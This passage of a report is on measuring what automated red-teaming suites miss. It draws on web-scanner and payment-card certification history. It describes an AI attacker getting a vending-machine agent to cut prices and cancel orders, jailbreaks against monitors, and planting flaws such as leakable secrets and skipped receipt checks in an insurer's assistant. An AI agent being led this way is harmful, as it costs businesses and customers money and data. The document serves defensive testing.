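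A year later, a far more powerful attacker did much better than people. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack other models. During training, GPT-Red competed with a varied group of defending models. It earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a raw language model into a finished product.

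OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on its own copy of Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, and human red-teamers in 13%. The comparison may favor GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 joined the original contest only for its second wave and received fewer attempts than the other models. If the human figure comes from that contest, people had relatively little time to break GPT-5.1. But this is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

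GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that manages a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first tried attacks on a simulation, then used the best ones on the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This is worrying for an insurer whose assistant can issue refunds.

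Attackers can also combine manual and automated methods. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute used both to find universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, against the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

### What ready-made suites offer

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use because it doesn't want attackers to have it. Ready-made suites have weaker automated attackers, but many of these do adapt. HackAgent includes tree search and a simpler method that rewrites a single prompt after each refusal. garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo also offer adaptive attacks, though users may have to switch them on.

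Nasr and colleagues would not call most of this adaptive. They reserve the word for attackers who study how a defense works, design the attack around it and put substantial resources into it. Running a generic program such as tree search with few resources doesn't qualify. One of their experiments tested a defense called MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about MELON, and 95% when it was told how MELON worked.

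The insurer can give a suite some of this advantage by including its filters and refund rules in the description of the target. The scan would then imitate a well-informed attacker, such as a former employee.

No published study seems to have run a suite on its default settings and then let skilled people attack the same target. The nearest comparisons are within a single tool, such as Franco's study and D'Angelo's scan of GPT-5.2. A good human red team could help fill this gap by attacking the 28 *GreyZone* scenarios that none of the four tools broke, to see how many the tools had missed.

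### When a strong attacker finds nothing

The vending machine case alone shows that automation can find serious weaknesses. Once an attack has worked, it doesn't matter whether it came from a person or a program. But whether a clean result is evidence that no weakness exists depends on how good the attacker is at finding weaknesses in that kind of system.

Even an excellent automated attacker can miss many attacks that work. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections then worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. When Anthropic tried the fixed attacks from Gray Swan's contest on the same model, they succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single try and 20.0% of the time within 15 tries. Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI, and the two companies' figures measure different things, because Anthropic's test used instructions hidden in outside material.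 Still, the attacks from a public contest succeeded far more often than those from the attacker that had helped to train the model.

Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do for a defense is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". This is right about proof, but a failed attempt by a good attacker is still some evidence. Let b be the chance, before the test, that a skilled person could break the system. Let m be the share of breakable systems on which the automated attacker finds nothing. After a clean result, the chance that the system is breakable is

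b × m / (b × m + 1 − b)

Their search failed to break 31% of the 29 scenarios, all of which people had broken. Suppose the insurer is initially 90% sure that a skilled person could break its assistant. If the search is as likely to miss a breakable assistant as it was to miss one of those scenarios, a clean result lowers the 90% to about 74% (0.279 / 0.379). AgentDojo's template had a 0% success rate on GPT-5 Mini in every set-up, including in many scenarios that the search could break. A test like that would miss almost every breakable assistant, so a clean result would leave the insurer about 90% sure that someone could break its assistant.

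Some defenses justify more confidence than any failed attack. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent decides on all its steps before it reads any outside material, because attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. A hidden instruction can't add a step to a plan that is already fixed. They point out that such designs suit only some tasks and make an agent less useful. For the insurer, a refund limit in the payment software would also hold however long an attacker spent adapting to the assistant.

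## Measuring what a scanner misses by planting known flaws

How much a clean scan should reassure the insurer depends on how often the suite finds nothing in a system that somebody could break. An ordinary scan can't measure this, because nobody has a complete list of a live system's weaknesses. People who test website scanners solved this problem by planting weaknesses in a site they built and counting how many each scanner reported.

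### Eleven scanners and a photo shop

For *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010), Doupé, Cova and Vigna built WackoPicko, a working website where people share, comment on and buy photos. They planted 16 flaws of kinds common on real sites, then ran 11 scanners on the site. A website scanner follows links to find a site's pages and forms, then sends attack text to each form and checks the response for signs that the attack worked.

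Each scanner ran in three set-ups. In the first, it received only the address of the home page. In the second, it also had a way to log in. In the third, a person browsed the site through the scanner before the scan, visiting the pages with flaws, uploading a picture, buying one and using a discount coupon. The false alarms in the table come from the third set-up.

| Scanner | Price | Flaws found unaided (of 16) | Flaws found in any set-up | False alarms |
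|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acunetix | $4,995–$6,350 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| WebInspect | $6,000–$30,000 | 5 | 6 | 297 |
| Burp | $191 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| N-Stalker | $899–$6,299 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| AppScan | $17,550–$32,500 | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| w3af | Free | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Paros | Free | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hailstorm | $10,000 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| NTOSpider | $10,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Milescan | $495–$1,495 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Grendel-Scan | Free | 0 | 2 | 16 |

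Testing 11 scanners on 16 flaws gave 176 possible detections. The scanners made 33 of these (19%) unaided, 38 (22%) once they could log in, and 50 (28%) after a person had navigated the application for them. All 11 scanners missed the same eight flaws in every set-up.

A group of students with average security skills found 15 of the 16 flaws. The paper doesn't give the number of students or the hours they worked, and most of the scans finished within half an hour, so the students may have had more time than the scanners. But their result shows that the flaws were not especially hard to find.

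Doupé and colleagues saw no strong link between price and performance. Burp, for example, cost $191 and found as many flaws as WebInspect and one more than AppScan. The paid tools found slightly more flaws on average than the free ones (4.9 against 3.7), but that difference means little because the comparison covered only three free tools and one website.

The number of false alarms a scanner raised didn't indicate how many flaws it found either. WebInspect and Acunetix each found six flaws, one with 297 false alarms and the other with four. Most false alarms across all the scanners were warnings that the site had revealed where it stored its files. In some cases, the scanner had typed a file name into a form and raised the alarm when the site displayed it.

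### Why the scanners missed so much

Scanners miss some flaws because they never reach them. WackoPicko had a flaw behind a form made with Flash, a technology for animated pages. No scanner found it unaided or when given a login, but six did after a person had visited the page, so those six could detect the flaw once they reached it. Jeremiah Grossman, the founder of WhiteHat Security, told Dark Reading that when scanners miss something, it is almost always because they didn't find the right link.

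That can't be the whole explanation, because the scanners still missed 72% of the flaws in the third set-up. One flaw was in the page for uploading pictures. After a demonstration, AppScan uploaded 324 pictures and WebInspect 166, but neither found the flaw.

The scanners had more trouble with actions that took several steps. To comment on a picture, a user had to write the comment, look at a preview and confirm it. The preview was safe, but the final page could run an attacker's code in other visitors' browsers. All the scanners posted a comment once a person had shown them how. WebInspect even posted one that exploited the flaw, but it didn't report it. Doupé and colleagues suspect that most scanners stopped testing once the preview proved safe, a shortcut that saves time on most pages. *Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) later presented a scanner designed to track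 how each action changes an application. A red-teaming suite that stops when the insurer's assistant asks for a policy number could miss later flaws in the same way.

Recognizing other flaws requires knowing what the site is for. A customer could apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the price fell to zero. The site worked without error, and a scanner has no information that the shop wants customers to use a coupon only once. The insurer's refund rules pose a similar problem, since a generic suite can't distinguish a generous payment from an improper one unless someone supplies them.

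Finally, a scanner can exploit a flaw but fail to report it, which in an AI suite would be a grader error. The administrator's account had an easily guessed password. NTOSpider guessed it and logged in but reported nothing, even though the site's response differed from its response to every failed attempt.

### Later tests, and how little they agreed

Larry Suto, a security consultant, ran seven scanners on all of the deliberately flawed websites that scanner vendors had built to demonstrate their products. SemiAccurate's *Web Security Scanners Evaluated* (2010), the first half of Suto's report, says that the scanners missed 49% of the flaws even when they had been given every page. The second half, also in SemiAccurate (2010), says that WebInspect missed 42% of the flaws on its own vendor's site.

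The true miss rate was probably higher, because Suto's list contained only flaws that at least one scanner had found. The same method would have left out eight of WackoPicko's 16 flaws, because none of the 11 scanners found them. The scanners' overall detection rate would then have been 57% (50 of 88 possible detections) instead of 28%. Estimating misses by comparing several AI suites with each other has the same problem, since the list would omit any attack that none of them tries.

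Suto also ranked the tools very differently. NTOSpider came first, finding 94% of the flaws, and WebInspect was the worst of the six tools that Suto trained. On WackoPicko, WebInspect had tied for the most flaws found and NTOSpider was near the bottom. Suto used newer versions of the tools, which may explain part of the reversal.

Bau, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) tested eight leading scanners in *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing*. Many missed "stored" attacks, in which a site saves an attacker's text and the harm occurs when the site later uses it. According to the study's slides, *State of The Art*, no scanner was among the top three for every type of flaw.

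About three years later, in *Vulnerability Factors in New Web Applications*, Bau, Wang and colleagues ran newer versions of four of the scanners on the same test site. The scanners found between 21% and 32% of the flaws. None had improved at finding SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a site's database, and three had become worse at finding some other kinds of injection.

The researchers then scanned 27 real applications. Each scanner ranked first on at least four of them by number of serious flaws found. On 11 applications, the best scanner found more than ten serious flaws and the worst found at most two. Even with 27 applications, the differences between the scanners' averages were not statistically significant. Bau and colleagues conclude that a comparison on a single test site doesn't predict how scanners will perform on others, and they advise buyers to test scanners on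 their own systems.

For the master's thesis *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest*, Khalil (2018) ran six scanners, five of them free, on the WackoPicko test site. All six missed the same eight flaws that every scanner had missed in 2010. Burp found six of the other eight on its default settings and all eight after careful configuration, while no scanner in 2010 had found more than six. On another test site, which was easy to crawl, the six scanners together found every flaw. Configuring Skipfish raised its detection rate on that site from 4% to 62.6%.

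Some services scan the whole internet and label machines with known vulnerabilities. *Trust but Verify* (Huang, Griffioen and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them, including the market leader Shodan, with a free scanner called Nuclei. Across about 105,000 real internet addresses, the tools disagreed widely. For 10 of the 17 vulnerabilities that Shodan tests for directly, Nuclei found 2 to 36 times as many affected addresses as Shodan did. Nobody could tell which tool was right because there was no record of which addresses were actually vulnerable.

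The researchers therefore put 43 machines of their own online for a week, 19 with a known vulnerability and 24 without. Nuclei found 15 of the 19 and raised no false alarms. Two faulty tests caused all four misses. Shodan found 12 and raised two false alarms, both on machines that reported the same software version as a vulnerable one but were protected by a patch or a safe setting.

Shodan also returned no result for three of the vulnerable machines. Huang and colleagues leave these out and report that Shodan detected 75% (12 of 16). A customer with those three machines would care more about the rate that counts them as misses, which is 63% (12 of 19). Attacks on an AI system that end in an error or a timeout can also be left out or counted as misses, and counting them is safer when estimating how much a scanner misses.

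These services look for published vulnerabilities in standard software, which is easier than finding new flaws in a custom website, so their higher scores are not evidence that scanners have improved since 2010.

### Planting flaws in a copy of the assistant

Some tests of AI suites have come close to this method. NVISO's chatbot had only one deliberate flaw, and the consultant who chose the attacks knew where it was. In *GreyZone*, all four suites failed on 28 scenarios, but it is unclear how many of those a better attacker could have won. With a planted flaw, the team knows that an attack can work.

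The insurer can do this on a private copy of its assistant, with invented customers and the dummy payment system. The table gives one example of each of four types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | What the team might plant | Evidence that an attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | An invented code word for the fraud team, placed in the system prompt | The code word appears in a reply |
| Over-broad tool permission | A policy search that opens any customer's file | The log shows that a user opened somebody else's policy |
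| Weakened refusal | A system prompt without the usual rule against helping customers exaggerate claims | A person reads the reply and finds such help |
| Multi-turn flaw | An instruction to skip the receipt check after approving one claim in a conversation | The payment system records a second refund with no receipt |

One person should plant the flaws and another should run the suite. The second person should know no more about the flawed version than they would about the live assistant, and should use the same settings as in a real scan. Otherwise, they will tend to choose attacks that suit the flaws.

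Whoever plants a flaw should also check that it can be exploited. WackoPicko's flaws were in its code, so the right attack worked reliably. A language model without a rule against exaggerated claims may still refuse to help with one nine times out of ten. The tester should therefore attack each planted flaw about ten times and record how often the attack succeeds. If it almost never does, a miss is little evidence against the suite. Some flaws should be harder to find than others, because finding five obvious ones is little evidence that a suite can find subtler ones.

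The team also needs copies without planted flaws. The live assistant may have flaws of its own, which every copy will share. A scan of an unaltered copy shows which findings the team should ignore when it counts the planted flaws. The team can test for false alarms with look-alikes, similar to Huang and colleagues' patched machines. For example, one copy could contain a code word that the assistant is allowed to give to customers.

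A flaw counts as found only if the report identifies it well enough for a developer to repair it. NTOSpider logged in successfully but did not meet this standard, so the flaw counts as missed.

### An example with 20 flaws

Suppose the team plants five flaws of each type, each in its own copy, and sends every copy the same 600 prompts. That takes 12,000 conversations. A team with less money could put several flaws in one copy, as in WackoPicko, but a weakened refusal might then make a secret easier to extract. The team runs the suite on its default settings first, then again with multi-turn attacks and a full description of the assistant.

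| Type of flaw | Planted | Found on default settings | Found in the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Over-broad tool permission | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Weakened refusal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Multi-turn flaw | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| All types | 20 | 11 | 15 |

With its default settings, the suite found 55% of the planted flaws. Like an overall pass rate, that figure depends on the mix of flaw types, so the team should report each type separately.

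Five flaws of each type are enough to reveal a large gap but not to measure it precisely. A suite that misses 45% of weakened refusals would still find all five about 5% of the time (0.55^5), and one that finds 45% of multi-turn flaws would miss all five just as often.

The logs can show at which step the first run missed each of the nine flaws. Suppose the single-message attacks ended too early to reach any of the five multi-turn flaws, and in two of the copies with a tool flaw, the suite sent no prompt about another customer's policy. In the third, an attack worked, but the grader passed a polite reply that contained a stranger's address. In the remaining copy, the suite tried to extract the secret but failed. The second run helped with the flaws the first never reached. Catching the leaked address requires a better grader, and extracting the secret requires better attacks, so more conversations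 of the same kind may not help with either.

The team can now put these shares into the formula for what a clean result is worth. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the live assistant has an over-broad tool permission, and a scan finds none. On default settings, the suite missed three in five planted flaws of this kind, so the chance falls only to 38% (0.3 / 0.8). On the second run's settings, it missed one in five, so the chance falls to 17% (0.1 / 0.6). For a multi-turn flaw, a clean scan on default settings leaves the chance at about 50%.

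If the scan does find real flaws, the planted ones help to estimate how many remain:

total real flaws ≈ real flaws found × flaws planted / planted flaws found

If the default scan finds two real tool flaws in the live assistant, the estimated total is 2 × 5 / 2 = 5, so about three remain undetected. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may well be harder, because the developers have already fixed the ones they noticed. The formula gives no estimate for multi-turn flaws, because the suite found none of the planted ones.

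### When the vendor knows the test

A fixed test becomes less useful once vendors know what is in it. Suto avoided the flawed websites that teachers use because, according to SemiAccurate, some vendors had programmed their scanners to report the known flaws on those sites. Suto compared this to memorising the answers to an exam. Doupé and colleagues built a new site partly because vendors might have optimised their tools for the well-known ones.

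Vendors also have good reason to care about published tests. As soon as Suto's report came out, the makers of Netsparker, a scanner Suto hadn't tested, ran the same test themselves. Invicti's *Netsparker Detects More Web Vulnerabilities Than Other Scanners in Larry Suto Report* (2010) advertised the result. The result may have been honest, but a vendor that runs a published test on its own product can choose not to publish a bad score.

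Vendors whose products did badly objected to the method. Acunetix complained that Suto had not given its scanner a login, and HP, which made WebInspect, disputed some of the flaws. CGISecurity considered both objections valid in *Larry Suto Web Application Security Scanner Comparison Report Inaccurate Vendors Say* (2010). A buyer can avoid some of these disputes by letting the vendor recommend settings before the test, without revealing the flaws.

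Vendors don't always solve a published test. WackoPicko had been public for eight years when Khalil used it, and half of its flaws still went undetected by every scanner. But tuning an AI suite to pass a test could be much easier than getting a scanner to detect a flaw in how a site handles coupons. If everyone tested suites with the same planted code word, a vendor could add one prompt that extracts it, and the suite would then score perfectly without getting better at finding other flaws.

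The insurer should therefore keep its flaws private and replace them regularly. Keeping them private is harder with a hosted suite, because the vendor can see the assistant's replies. Suto noticed a related problem with Qualys, which ran its scans as a service, so its staff could have tested the sites by hand and added what they found to the report. Suto saw no sign of this, and Qualys's poor score made it unlikely.

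The insurer also needs new flaws if its team has kept adjusting the suite's settings until it found all 20. Old versions of the assistant are a good source. Bau and colleagues tested scanners on earlier releases of popular web software, whose flaws were already public. The insurer could restore the version from just before a repair and see whether the suite finds the flaw that a customer or employee reported. It would first have to remove any regression test written to catch that flaw.

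## When a passing scan became a certificate: payment card security

Since the 2000s, the payment card industry has relied on scans that are supposed to show that an online shop protects its customers' card details. The industry therefore has a long record of what happens when companies need a pass and can choose who scans them. Researchers can test this kind of certificate much as they would test a scanner, by building an unsafe shop and seeing whether it passes.

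### Who needs a scan, and what it covers

Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, formed the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006. The council maintains a security standard for businesses that handle card details, with 12 main requirements ranging from firewalls to staff policies. A merchant has to show its bank that it meets the standard, or it may lose the account that lets it take cards.

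External scans are one part of the evidence. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) says that most kinds of merchant with internet-facing systems need a passing scan at least every three months. The latest version of the standard extends this to online shops that outsource their payment page, because criminals were attacking those shops "at alarming rates". That version took full effect on 31 March 2025, according to Clone Systems' *PCI Scanning Guide 2026*.

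Only an approved scanning vendor (ASV) can carry out the scan. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (2017), the council vets the company, then the employees who will run the scans, and an independent laboratory tests the scanning service. If all three pass, the council adds the company and its service to a public list. Vendors must requalify every year. The council's *Approved Scanning Vendors* cautions that approval means only that a vendor has met these requirements.

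The merchant picks a vendor from the list and pays for the scan. It must also make sure that the scan covers the right systems, including any website that another company hosts for it. According to WithPCI, an unofficial copy of the standard, the merchant and the vendor work out the details of the target between them.

A merchant passes if the report contains no flaws ranked medium or high. Tenable's *Disputes* sets the threshold at 4.0 on CVSS, a common 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws. A merchant that fails can repair the flaws and repeat the scan until it passes. It can also argue that a finding is wrong, or that other protections make the flaw harmless, and one of the vendor's engineers decides. Vendors may lower a flaw's rating themselves, though the PCI Security Standards Council (2017) tells them to consider the particular merchant's systems rather than rely on general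 assumptions. Scanners raise false alarms, so some process like this is necessary, but it leaves the decision to a company that the merchant is paying.

Even a strict scan would cover only part of the standard. The council compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked. A penetration test, in which a person tries to break in, is more like picking the lock. Many requirements also concern things that nobody can see from outside. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) judged that a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive questionnaire that merchants fill in about their own security.

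On-site auditors can check much of the rest, for example by examining databases and interviewing staff. But the card companies generally require audits only for merchants with more than six million transactions a year, and for some with more than one million. For other merchants, the bank relies on the scan and the merchant's own answers.

### A shop that should have failed

Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop and planted 35 flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside. The other six involved stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers. Under the rules, 26 of the 29 were serious enough that a shop should not pass until it had fixed them.

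The researchers then tried six scanning services, four from approved vendors and two from unapproved companies that sold scans for the same purpose. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place, to measure how many it could find. The researchers repaired only what the service told them to repair, then had it scan the shop again, to measure how unsafe a shop could be and still get its certificate.

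| Service | Price | Approved | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left in the certified shop | Of those left, found but allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |

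Every service certified a shop with serious flaws. Scanner 2 did best, but the shop it certified still had seven flaws, all of which should have disqualified it. Two of them allowed SQL injection, one on the administrator login page. Scanner 3 certified the shop after only three repairs, with 25 flaws remaining.

The services missed some of these flaws, but they found others and passed the shop anyway. All six noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which should mean automatic failure. Only Scanners 2 and 5 failed the shop for it. The other four recorded it as a minor finding and issued the certificate. A bank that checked only whether the shop had passed would not learn about the open database, even though the scanning service had found it.

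The services were weakest on flaws in the shop's own code. Scanner 2 found two of the eight, including one that lets another website send requests in a logged-in customer's name, and the others found none. Each service sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Scanners 1 and 4 sent the most but found fewer flaws than Scanner 2, which sent about 64,000. As with attack prompts, sending more requests didn't make a scan better at finding flaws.

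A higher price also didn't guarantee a better scan. Scanners 1 and 4 produced identical results because Scanner 4's vendor uses Scanner 1's system, yet one cost six times as much as the other. Scanner 5, the cheapest approved service, left fewer flaws in place than either of them.

Scanner 2 was so strict that it wrongly flagged the feature that lets shoppers change currency as a sign of SQL injection, and the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get their certificate. A merchant in that position might well be tempted to look for a less demanding vendor.

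Rahaman and colleagues next checked 1,203 real online shops that take cards. To avoid disrupting the shops, they wrote a light scanner that tested for only 17 of the flaws. It found at least one disqualifying flaw on 86% of the sites. For example, 14% allowed unencrypted connections and 5% had a database port open to the internet.

The 86% is harder to interpret than the results from the test shop. The researchers didn't know whether each site had passed a scan, but they assumed most had, because banks require it. By far the most common disqualifying flaw, on 63% of the sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. Only Scanner 2 had reported this flaw on the test shop, so many merchants may never have heard about it from their vendor. But 43% of the sites had two or more disqualifying flaws, so at least that many would have failed even without the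 script check.

The council told the researchers that it had sent their paper to the companies that run its test sites. It said it keeps changing those sites to stop vendors from learning the answers, and that it routinely warns vendors or removes them from the list after feedback from their customers. This feedback is unlikely to expose lenient vendors, because a merchant that passes easily has little reason to complain. The council also pointed out that some flaws are hard to test for without disturbing a live site. That could explain some of the misses, but not the certificates vendors issued despite flaws they had already found.

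The study is now seven years old and tested only six services, two of which share a system, on a single shop. The researchers withheld the vendors' names, partly because some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish test results, so a merchant could not use the study to find the strictest vendor.

### Why a lenient vendor can do well

Jeremiah Grossman of WhiteHat Security, itself an approved vendor, complained that merchants were choosing whichever vendor was likely to find the least (Vaas, 2007, *Security Experts*). Some of WhiteHat's customers had argued about the severity of a flaw because they needed to pass, and WhiteHat sent them to another vendor that it expected to be easier on them.

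Rich Mogull, an independent security consultant, similarly told Vaas that merchants demanded a competitive price and warned vendors that they would go elsewhere if the scan was too tough.

A vendor may therefore lose a customer immediately if it reports an inconvenient flaw, but will probably keep the customer if it misses the flaw, and may never hear about it again. Grossman knew of no vendor that had been penalized for certifying a shop that was later breached. Bob Russo, the council's general manager, replied that vendors had to pass an "arduous" test of their tools, but said the council did not investigate breaches. Merchants also have little to fear from a false pass in the short run. Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for lying on the questionnaire, although a card company may fine a merchant if a breach reveals that it broke the rules.

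Grossman and Mogull were well placed to hear what merchants wanted, but neither said how often merchants switched vendors to get a pass. Grossman also had a commercial interest, because his company sold more thorough testing. The results from the test shop fit their account but don't prove it, since vendors could also have issued those certificates out of carelessness.

By 2017, the council's conflict-of-interest rules prohibited vendors from scanning companies they owned. Vendors also had to disclose whether a merchant used any of their security products and keep their scanning staff free of conflicts from consulting work. These rules address another of Mogull's complaints, that vendors sold repairs for the flaws they found. But the merchant still chooses and pays the vendor, much as the insurer chooses its own suite and attacks.

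Rahaman and colleagues are fairly optimistic that the council could improve matters, because it approves every vendor and can raise the standard for all of them at once. If it succeeded, a merchant that disliked a strict scan could not switch to a lenient vendor.

### Seals that shoppers could see

Companies also began to use scans to reassure shoppers by displaying security seals, small images on a website that usually include the name of the company that checked the site. One of the best-known seals, from ScanAlert, read "Hacker Safe". Dark Reading's *'Hacker Safe': Safe for Hackers* reported that hackers had found about a dozen sites with this seal that were open to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs code in a visitor's browser.

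ScanAlert said that it had already told the sites about these flaws. The sites could keep the seal because only flaws that threatened the integrity of data on a site's server counted against it. Engineers may have found this rule defensible, but shoppers were unlikely to guess it from the words "Hacker Safe".

In *Clubbing Seals*, Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues (2014) tested security seals by building a web shop with 12 planted flaws and obtaining seals or free trials from eight providers. The best provider found 45% of the flaws within the scope of its service, and two found none. Those two only looked for open ports and certain files, which can't reveal flaws in a shop's own code. Three ordinary website scanners found 45% to 55% of the flaws, so most providers did worse than tools merchants could have run themselves.

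The researchers also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them by hand, and nine agreed. They spent at most one working day on each site and found severe flaws in seven. At three of the four shops among the nine, they could order goods or services at prices they chose themselves. One site returned a database error before they had tested it, because their request for permission contained an apostrophe. The nine sites may not be typical, but owners who expected to do badly would presumably have been less likely to agree.

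Even if the scans were poor, sites with seals might still have been safer because their owners cared more about security. To check this, Van Goethem and colleagues matched 2,238 of these sites with sites that had no seal but were of the same type and similar popularity, then compared the two groups on nine signs of good or bad security practice. The sites with seals did better on one sign and worse on two, with no clear difference on the other six.

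Seals could even help attackers. When a site failed its scan and its owner didn't repair the flaw in time, most providers made the seal invisible. Shoppers never saw a bad result, but an attacker monitoring the site could infer from the missing seal that it probably had a weakness. Over two months, seals disappeared or reappeared on 333 sites.

ControlScan sold card-security scans to merchants and offered a seal called Verified Secure. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that a shop whose scan found an actual or potential severe flaw could still display a different seal, called Registered Member. Visitors who clicked on it read that the shop was "currently working towards" meeting the card standard. According to the FTC, ControlScan let such shops display the seal indefinitely without checking whether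 they were fixing anything. The seals also carried the current date, although the company scanned sites once a week at most and never rechecked some of them.

ControlScan settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The company had to tell its customers to take down the seals (FTC, 2010). A judgment of $750,000 was suspended because ControlScan couldn't pay, but its founder agreed to give up $102,000.

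### Who applies for a certificate

A certificate can be worse than uninformative if it appeals most to companies with something to hide. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied seals for privacy and good conduct from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. Edelman judged sites using data from SiteAdvisor, which automatically checked websites for problems such as spam, spyware and scams. Of the TRUSTe-certified sites in the sample, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites.

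Edelman gives a simple condition for a certificate to be good news about a site. Let t mean that a site is trustworthy, and s that it has the seal. Learning that a site has the seal should raise a shopper's confidence only if

P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

In other words, trustworthy sites must be more likely than untrustworthy ones to have the seal. In Edelman's data, 874 of about 516,000 trustworthy sites had it, or 17 in every 10,000. Among the untrustworthy sites, 50 of about 13,200 had it, or 38 in every 10,000. A shopper who knew this should have been slightly more suspicious of a site with the seal.

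Edelman attributes this to TRUSTe relying largely on what sites reported about themselves and earning its fees from the companies it certified. Untrustworthy sites could get the seal easily and had more to gain from looking respectable. A stricter program, BBBOnLine, seemed to do better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites out of 287, though that is too few to be sure of the difference. The program later closed to new applicants. Its careful checks had been slow, which suggests that a stricter certificate can be hard to offer at scale.

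TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Edelman also used a different measure from TRUSTe, whose rules allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that shoppers cared about such behavior whether or not the rules covered it.

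The FTC later brought its own case against TRUSTe. It alleged that between 2006 and 2013 the company failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe settled, and the FTC (2015) approved an order forbidding it to misrepresent how it certifies companies.

### Breaches at companies that had passed

Critics of payment card certification often point to companies that passed an assessment and then lost their customers' data. An early example is CardSystems, a card payment processor. Thieves broke into its computers some time before June 2005 and exposed the data of 40 million cardholders. According to Vaas, CardSystems said that an independent assessor had audited it in December 2003 and that Visa had approved it in June 2004. MasterCard said the company had never shown that it met MasterCard's standards.

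CardSystems admitted that it had been storing data from the cards' magnetic stripes, which the card standard forbids. An auditor with access to the databases could have found this data, but an external scan could not, just as it could not have found the six storage flaws in the test shop. The auditor may have missed the data, or CardSystems may have started storing it after the audit. Either way, anyone who relied on the approval would have misunderstood how the company handled cards.

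The American retailer Target lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013, even though it had been marked as compliant. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the loss to insecure practices inside Target's network. The required external scans look only at systems that face the internet, so even a perfect scan could have missed those practices. The insurer's scan has a similar limit, because attacking the assistant through its chat window doesn't test who can get into the payment system behind it. A retailer of Target's size would also have needed an on-site audit, so weak scanning can't be the whole explanation.

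In 2007, a council spokesperson gave Vaas the council's standard reply to such cases, that no compliant organization had ever suffered a breach. CardSystems, for instance, could not have complied, because it was storing forbidden data. This reply has some merit, since thieves can't steal data that a company hasn't kept, so following that rule would have protected the cardholders. The council also said that the audit had taken place more than a year before the breach, and a company's security can change a lot in a year.

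However, this defense concerns companies that actually meet the standard, and a bank or customer can see only which companies have passed. If investigators find a violation after every breach and say the company wasn't compliant, no breach can disprove the claim that compliant companies are never breached. The claim also can't help anyone decide in advance whether to trust a certificate.

Even a finding that every breached company had broken the rules would be weaker evidence than it seems. Interpreting it requires knowing how many companies that were not breached had also broken the rules. If 86% of all merchants had a disqualifying flaw, as in the survey of online shops, and these flaws had nothing to do with breaches, there would still be about a 22% chance (0.86^10) that all of the next ten breached merchants had one. Investigators who can inspect a company's internal systems will find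 more violations than an outside scan. If they would find a violation at 95% of merchants, the chance would be about 60%. A fair test would include equally thorough inspections of similar merchants that had not been breached.

The delay between scans also makes it hard to tell whether the standard failed or the merchant stopped following it. The council's 2024 guide cites the security company Qualys, which found that attackers exploited a quarter of high-risk flaws on the day they became public and three quarters within 19 days. A merchant that scans every three months could pass honestly and be open to attack long before its next scan. The council recommends scanning more often but doesn't require it.

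### Can basic certification still help?

The requirements behind a weak certificate may still be useful. Mogull criticized the card scheme but told Vaas that it was forcing companies to look at their security again. Big retailers had begun to encrypt data from their in-store payment terminals, which Mogull said they had never done before. The planted-flaw test also gives this view some support. To pass Scanner 2, Rahaman and colleagues had to make their shop considerably safer, even though seven serious flaws remained.

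The most striking figure comes from a different scheme, Cyber Essentials, a British government program that certifies organizations for basic protections such as firewalls and up-to-date software. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech marking the program's tenth anniversary in October 2024, the cybersecurity minister said that certified organizations were 92% less likely than others to make an insurance claim.

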